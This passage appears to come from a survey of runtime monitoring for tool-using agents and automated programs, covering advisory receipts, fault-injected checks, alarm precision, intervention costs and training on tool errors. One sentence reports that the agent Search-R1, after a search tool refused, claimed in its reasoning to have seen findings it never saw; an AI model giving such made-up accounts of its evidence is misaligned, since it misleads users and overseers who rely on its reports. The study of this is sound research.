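The system also learns which fields a result should contain and their types. Learning takes under two seconds and requires no model calls. But the system can learn a rule from only a few examples, so if a price is positive three times, a legitimate zero the fourth time may set off a false alarm.

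When a result breaks a contract, the monitor leaves the result in place and attaches an advisory receipt. In one case, a weather tool returned text in the field `celsius_now`, which had always held a whole number. The receipt marked the result as inconsistent, included the field's name and its expected and observed types, and listed two tools the agent could call to recover, including the original tool. The agent could call either tool, do something else or ignore the receipt.

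The main test used ToolMaze, the benchmark from Zhu and colleagues' experiments with alerted prompts. The table shows how many tasks agents completed with and without receipts.

| Setting | Without receipts | With receipts |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, quiet faults, four models | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 |
| ToolMaze, quiet faults, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| τ-bench, invalid order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
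| τ-bench, payments that do not match the items | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| AppWorld, missing fields or wrong types | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| ToolMaze, no faults | 74 of 114 | 74 of 114 |

With receipts, completion on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across the four main models. Receipts helped most where the fault would otherwise have blocked the task. In the AppWorld test and the τ-bench test with mismatched payments, most agents finished despite the fault, so receipts could not raise completion as much.

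The monitor flagged 79.6% of quiet faults and 1.39% of correct results. An agent receives many results in one run, so false alarms affect a larger share of runs than of results. If false alarms were independent, about 13% of runs with ten correct results would contain at least one. Of the 114 runs without faults, 14 had a false alarm. In these fault-free runs, five workflows succeeded only with the monitor on and five only with it off, so the monitor made no overall difference to success, though it may have harmed individual runs.

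### The useful part of a warning

To find out which part of the receipt helped, the researchers attached a general caution to every tool result, with or without the list of recovery tools. Agents completed 29 of the 114 tasks with faults when they had no warning, 30 with the caution alone, and 43 with the caution and the list. The result for the caution alone fits Kraishan's finding that a request to check each result had no detectable effect. A caution gives agents a reason to doubt a result, and the list adds tools they can use in response.

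Part of the gain probably came from learning which tools could replace each other, not from the detector, because the list helped even when it accompanied every result, good or bad. The tool descriptions did not include this information, so adding it to them would be a simpler remedy to try first. The detector's clearest advantage was that it issued fewer warnings. In a related comparison, it issued 80 to 91 per model, compared with about 600 when a warning followed every result.

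The monitor was also worse at detecting faults that the contracts were not designed to express. One test used faults based on the types of production incidents that Wu had described, and whoever designed them had not seen the contract types. The monitor caught about 46% of these faults. On one of the two models tested, it caught 25 of 30 faults that changed structured values, such as a number or category, but only 6 of 27 faults hidden in plausible text. For example, it would probably miss a stale document that had the right fields.

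A model can review each step instead, but this costs more. In a comparison on 80 workflows, receipts raised completion by 15 percentage points and model costs by 7%. A reviewer model that checked calls before they ran raised costs by 498% and completion by only 3.75 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The researchers adapted the reviewer from another system, so a better-tuned one might help more.

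### Testing a check with deliberate faults

Nobody has to write learned contracts by hand, but they cover only the regularities that the mining software looks for. An agent can write its own check of whether its program serves its purpose, as Codex did once it knew what an alarm was for. However, the agent can then build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the check. Just as held-out tests can expose a faulty tool, a check needs a similar test that includes failures it should catch.

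In *Predictive Code Worlds*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2026) built such a test for programs that control simulated robots. A small model, Qwen3.8-Flash, first writes code that turns camera data into measurements, such as how far a drawer is open, and then writes a program that uses them. Once the program works, the model adds a prediction for each subgoal, specifying a quantity to measure, the range expected after success, and a separate range expected after the most likely failure. The result is "pass" if the measurement falls in the success range, "fail" if it falls in the failure range, and "unknown" if it falls in neither or the robot cannot see the object.

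A working program rarely fails during development, so there is little evidence on whether its "fail" verdicts are right. Wang and colleagues therefore cause failures on purpose, for instance by making the robot drop an object or by pushing a drawer back. They compare the verdicts with the injected faults and the outcomes of the trials. If $n$ verdicts of one kind have labels and a share $\hat p$ of them is correct, that kind of verdict may affect the program only if

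$$n \ge 5 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat p \ge \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{for "pass"},\\ 0.8 & \text{for "fail"}.\end{cases}$$

The standard for "pass" is stricter than for "fail" because a wrong "pass" lets the robot continue from an unfinished subgoal, while a wrong "fail" usually only makes the robot repeat work. A certified "fail" sends the program back to the earliest subgoal that no longer holds. If a verdict is uncertified or unknown, the program continues as it normally would.

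In one task, the robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. The first prediction counted the drawer as open above 0.05 metres, but an injected push left it open by about 0.055 metres, which still counted as open. Only 13 of 20 "pass" verdicts were correct, so they did not qualify. The model raised the threshold to 0.10 metres, after which 38 of 41 "pass" verdicts and all 11 "fail" verdicts were correct. In a later test, the drawer slid back while the robot was carrying the bowl. The program detected this, reopened the drawer and placed the bowl inside. With predictions switched off, the bowl ended up on top of the closed drawer.

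| Condition | Success without predictions | Success with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, no disturbance | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Six tasks, disturbed during an operation | 69% | 80% |
| Six tasks, subgoal undone after confirmation | 11% | 29% |

When Wang and colleagues switched off the predictions in the finished programs, success in the last condition fell to 14%. The gain therefore came mostly from using the predictions during the run, not from the extra development. Of the 42 predictions in the programs for the six disturbed tasks, ordinary trials certified the "fail" verdict of only one, and injected faults raised this to 13. The other 29 could not send the program back, which helps explain why most episodes with an undone subgoal still failed.

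With only five independent labels, a verdict that was right half the time by luck would meet the standard for "fail" in about 19% of cases. Even so, certified "pass" verdicts agreed with the final outcome 96.6% of the time in new episodes, compared with 70.6% for uncertified ones. But the test disturbances closely resembled the faults used in development, so these results don't show how the checks would handle a failure nobody had thought to inject.

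The same method could work for the invoice routine. Its developer could reverse the order list in a copy of the website and see whether the check raises an alarm. The developer would also have to test the check on ordinary months, because only normal runs can reveal false alarms.

### How many alarms are real

Most alarms in the first section's example were false, and a monitor that misses fewer failures does only slightly better. Suppose, as an illustration, that a program fails on 2% of days, and that its monitor misses 8% of the failures and raises false alarms on 5% of normal days. These are roughly the outcome rule's rates in Cao and colleagues' autoscaling experiments. The share of alarms that are real is

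$$s = \frac{0.02 \times 0.92}{0.02 \times 0.92 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27.$$

So about 27% of the alarms are real, even though the monitor catches nearly every failure. Catching every failure would raise this share to only 29%, while cutting false alarms to 1% of normal days would raise it to 65%. When failures are rare, reducing false alarms usually raises an alarm's credibility more than reducing misses does.

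In four of Cao and colleagues' five domains, the general monitor also reacted to more than half of the harmless changes. If a website often updates its design, a monitor that looks for any change could therefore call the agent back many times needlessly.

This difficulty is hard to see in tests where most runs fail. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) recommends a strict threshold for automatic intervention and a looser one for alerting a person. On records from a coding agent, the strict setting caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. The looser one caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were real. For a similar version of the monitor, the share of alarms that were real was only 1.02 times the overall failure rate, which implies that about 84% of the runs failed. Raising an alarm on every run would have been right almost as often as using the looser setting.

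### When a call is worth its cost

Even if only 27% of alarms are real, calling the agent can be worthwhile. What matters is what *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls intervention advantage, the expected benefit of intervening compared with letting the agent continue. For an unattended program, the net value of answering an alarm is roughly

$$s\,r\,L - (1-s)\,h - c.$$

Here $s$ is the share of alarms that are real, $r$ is the chance that a repair works, and $L$ is the output that would be lost without a repair. A needless session does damage $h$ on average, for instance by breaking a working program, and every session uses resources worth $c$.

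In the same illustration, suppose that repairs succeed 90% of the time, a needless session does damage worth a tenth of a day's output, and each session costs as much as a day's output is worth. Calling the agent back is then worthwhile if the failure would otherwise have lost more than about 4.4 days of output. The monitor is clearly worth having if nobody would notice the failure for a month, but probably not if a person reads the output every morning.

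Cao and colleagues' replays show a similar balance. Across 48 autoscaling deployments in changed environments, the ten-day value was 0.63 with no calls, 0.74 when the programs' own checks triggered the calls, and 0.89 when the general monitor did. With one day of output deducted for each session, the last two values fell to 0.70 and 0.81. The general monitor still had the highest value, but its calls reduced the value in deployments where the program had kept working. About half of these deployments failed, far more than in the illustration, so the comparison favours a sensitive monitor.

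Robots can reverse the balance, because stopping a good run is expensive and a failed run soon ends by itself. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if each alarm stops a simulated robot and resets the task. In simplified notation, the break-even false-alarm rate is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,b}{k},$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures detected, $b$ is the cost saved by stopping a failed run early, and $k$ is the cost of stopping a good one. In one test, 13.7% of runs failed and the monitor detected 87.9% of them. An early stop saved only 0.09 times the cost of a reset, because most alarms came late, while a needless stop cost 1.24 times as much as a reset. The monitor could therefore afford false alarms in 1.01% of good runs. It raised them in 7.25%, so the robot would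 have done better without it.

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have been worthwhile in the two main tests only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of good runs. This assumes that a reset uses ten times the resources of a typical successful run. Having the robot back off and try again instead reduced the extra resource use to between a third and a thirteenth, although no monitor reliably beat leaving the robot alone in those tests. The response to an alarm therefore affects how close a monitor comes to being worthwhile.

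Interrupting a language-model agent can also break a run that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compared matched runs with and without interventions. If interventions rescue a share $r$ of failing runs and break a share $q$ of successful ones, they help overall only when the original failure rate is above $q/(r+q)$. In one set of tasks, interventions rescued 7 runs and broke 11. In another, they could help overall only if the agent failed more than 74% of its tasks without them.

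False alarms matter less for agents that usually fail. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trained a monitor to stop unpromising runs of a small coding agent while keeping false alarms within a set limit. The monitor cut the text the model read and wrote by 34%, but its false-alarm rate was 13.6%. Only 18% of the agent's outputs were correct before the monitor was added, so there were few good runs to stop by mistake.

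### Advice, refusals and hard stops

An alarm can go to the agent doing the task, the author of a program, or a person. While an agent is working, putting a receipt in its context adds little overhead and leaves the agent free to disagree. After 484 receipts in the main ToolMaze tests, agents switched to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% of the time, retried 14.0% of the time, and made no further tool calls 3.9% of the time.

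Agents can ignore a tool's warning or refusal, and the wording affects how often they do. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested search tools that warned agents or refused to return results when the tools lacked the needed evidence. Across two models that generally heeded refusals, agents declined to answer 29.2% of the time after a mild warning with the search results still visible, and 92.5% of the time after a refusal with a direct instruction. A third agent, Search-R1, almost never declined. It searched more after a refusal, and in 72% of its wrong answers it reported findings in its reasoning that it had never seen.

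*AgentLTL* (2026) checks tool calls against rules about order and arguments. In one mode, it blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, which then usually tries something else. Models repeated the blocked call at most 4.08% of the time for any type of rule, but the warnings added about six to ten tool calls per run for some models. Another mode can end the run, which prevents further violations, but a false alarm then leaves the task unfinished.

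A check should therefore respond more forcefully when an action would be harder to undo. *AgentTether* (2026) uses its most sensitive thresholds for destructive actions and its least sensitive ones for gathering information, and it picks the least disruptive response available. If an agent is about to delete customer records, stopping it needlessly is probably less harmful than missing a warning. Advice is usually enough when the agent is reading a file.

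No model reads a receipt while a task program runs unattended, so the alarm has to start a new session or notify a person. Most alarms will be false when failures are rare, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review. Reviewers can then start with the most suspicious runs and stop when they run out of time.

### Training agents on real errors

Designers can also train the agent to handle failures better, as Singh and colleagues did with changed environments. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) based the training in *Agent-Reflex* on errors from real tool use. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks and recorded 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 were errors. The most common errors were unavailable servers (33.6%), missing permissions (17.9%) and timeouts (14.7%).

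They then built 557 simulated services and replaced about one in five tool results with such errors. Training had three stages:

1. Nine models attempted tasks in these services. One of the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules.
2. The system returned failed runs to the point just before the first mistake and showed Qwen3-8B, the model in training, a matching rule. It kept only continuations that solved the task, then deleted the rule from the training example so that the model would learn to recover without it. Other examples restarted the task from the beginning or included a correction from a simulated user.
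3. Reinforcement learning mixed normal runs with runs that contained errors. It rewarded success and also reinforced actions that the model found more likely when it could see the relevant rule.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6. On AgentNoiseBench, which adds faulty tool results and confusing user messages, its score rose from 12.3 to 29.1, and the best other method at this size scored 25.9. The added noise threw the trained model off course in 28.5% of runs, compared with 56.1% for the original model.

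Much of the gain seems to come from better general ability. In the customer-service part of AgentNoiseBench, the original model's score with faulty tools was 54% of its normal score, and the trained model's was 62%. The faulty-tool and normal scores use different measures, so these percentages are useful only for comparing the two models. Judged by them, robustness improved much less than the scores did. In the part that covers deliveries and travel, the percentage rose more, from 29% to 54%, but the original model's score was very low.

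Nearly all the training errors produced explicit error messages, so the method mainly teaches agents how to respond to those. It may still help with some failures that produce no error message, since the trained model clearly outperformed both comparison models on misleading and incomplete tool results that looked well formed. Dong and colleagues note that their library of recovery rules does not adapt when tools change, so someone would have to update it and probably retrain the model.
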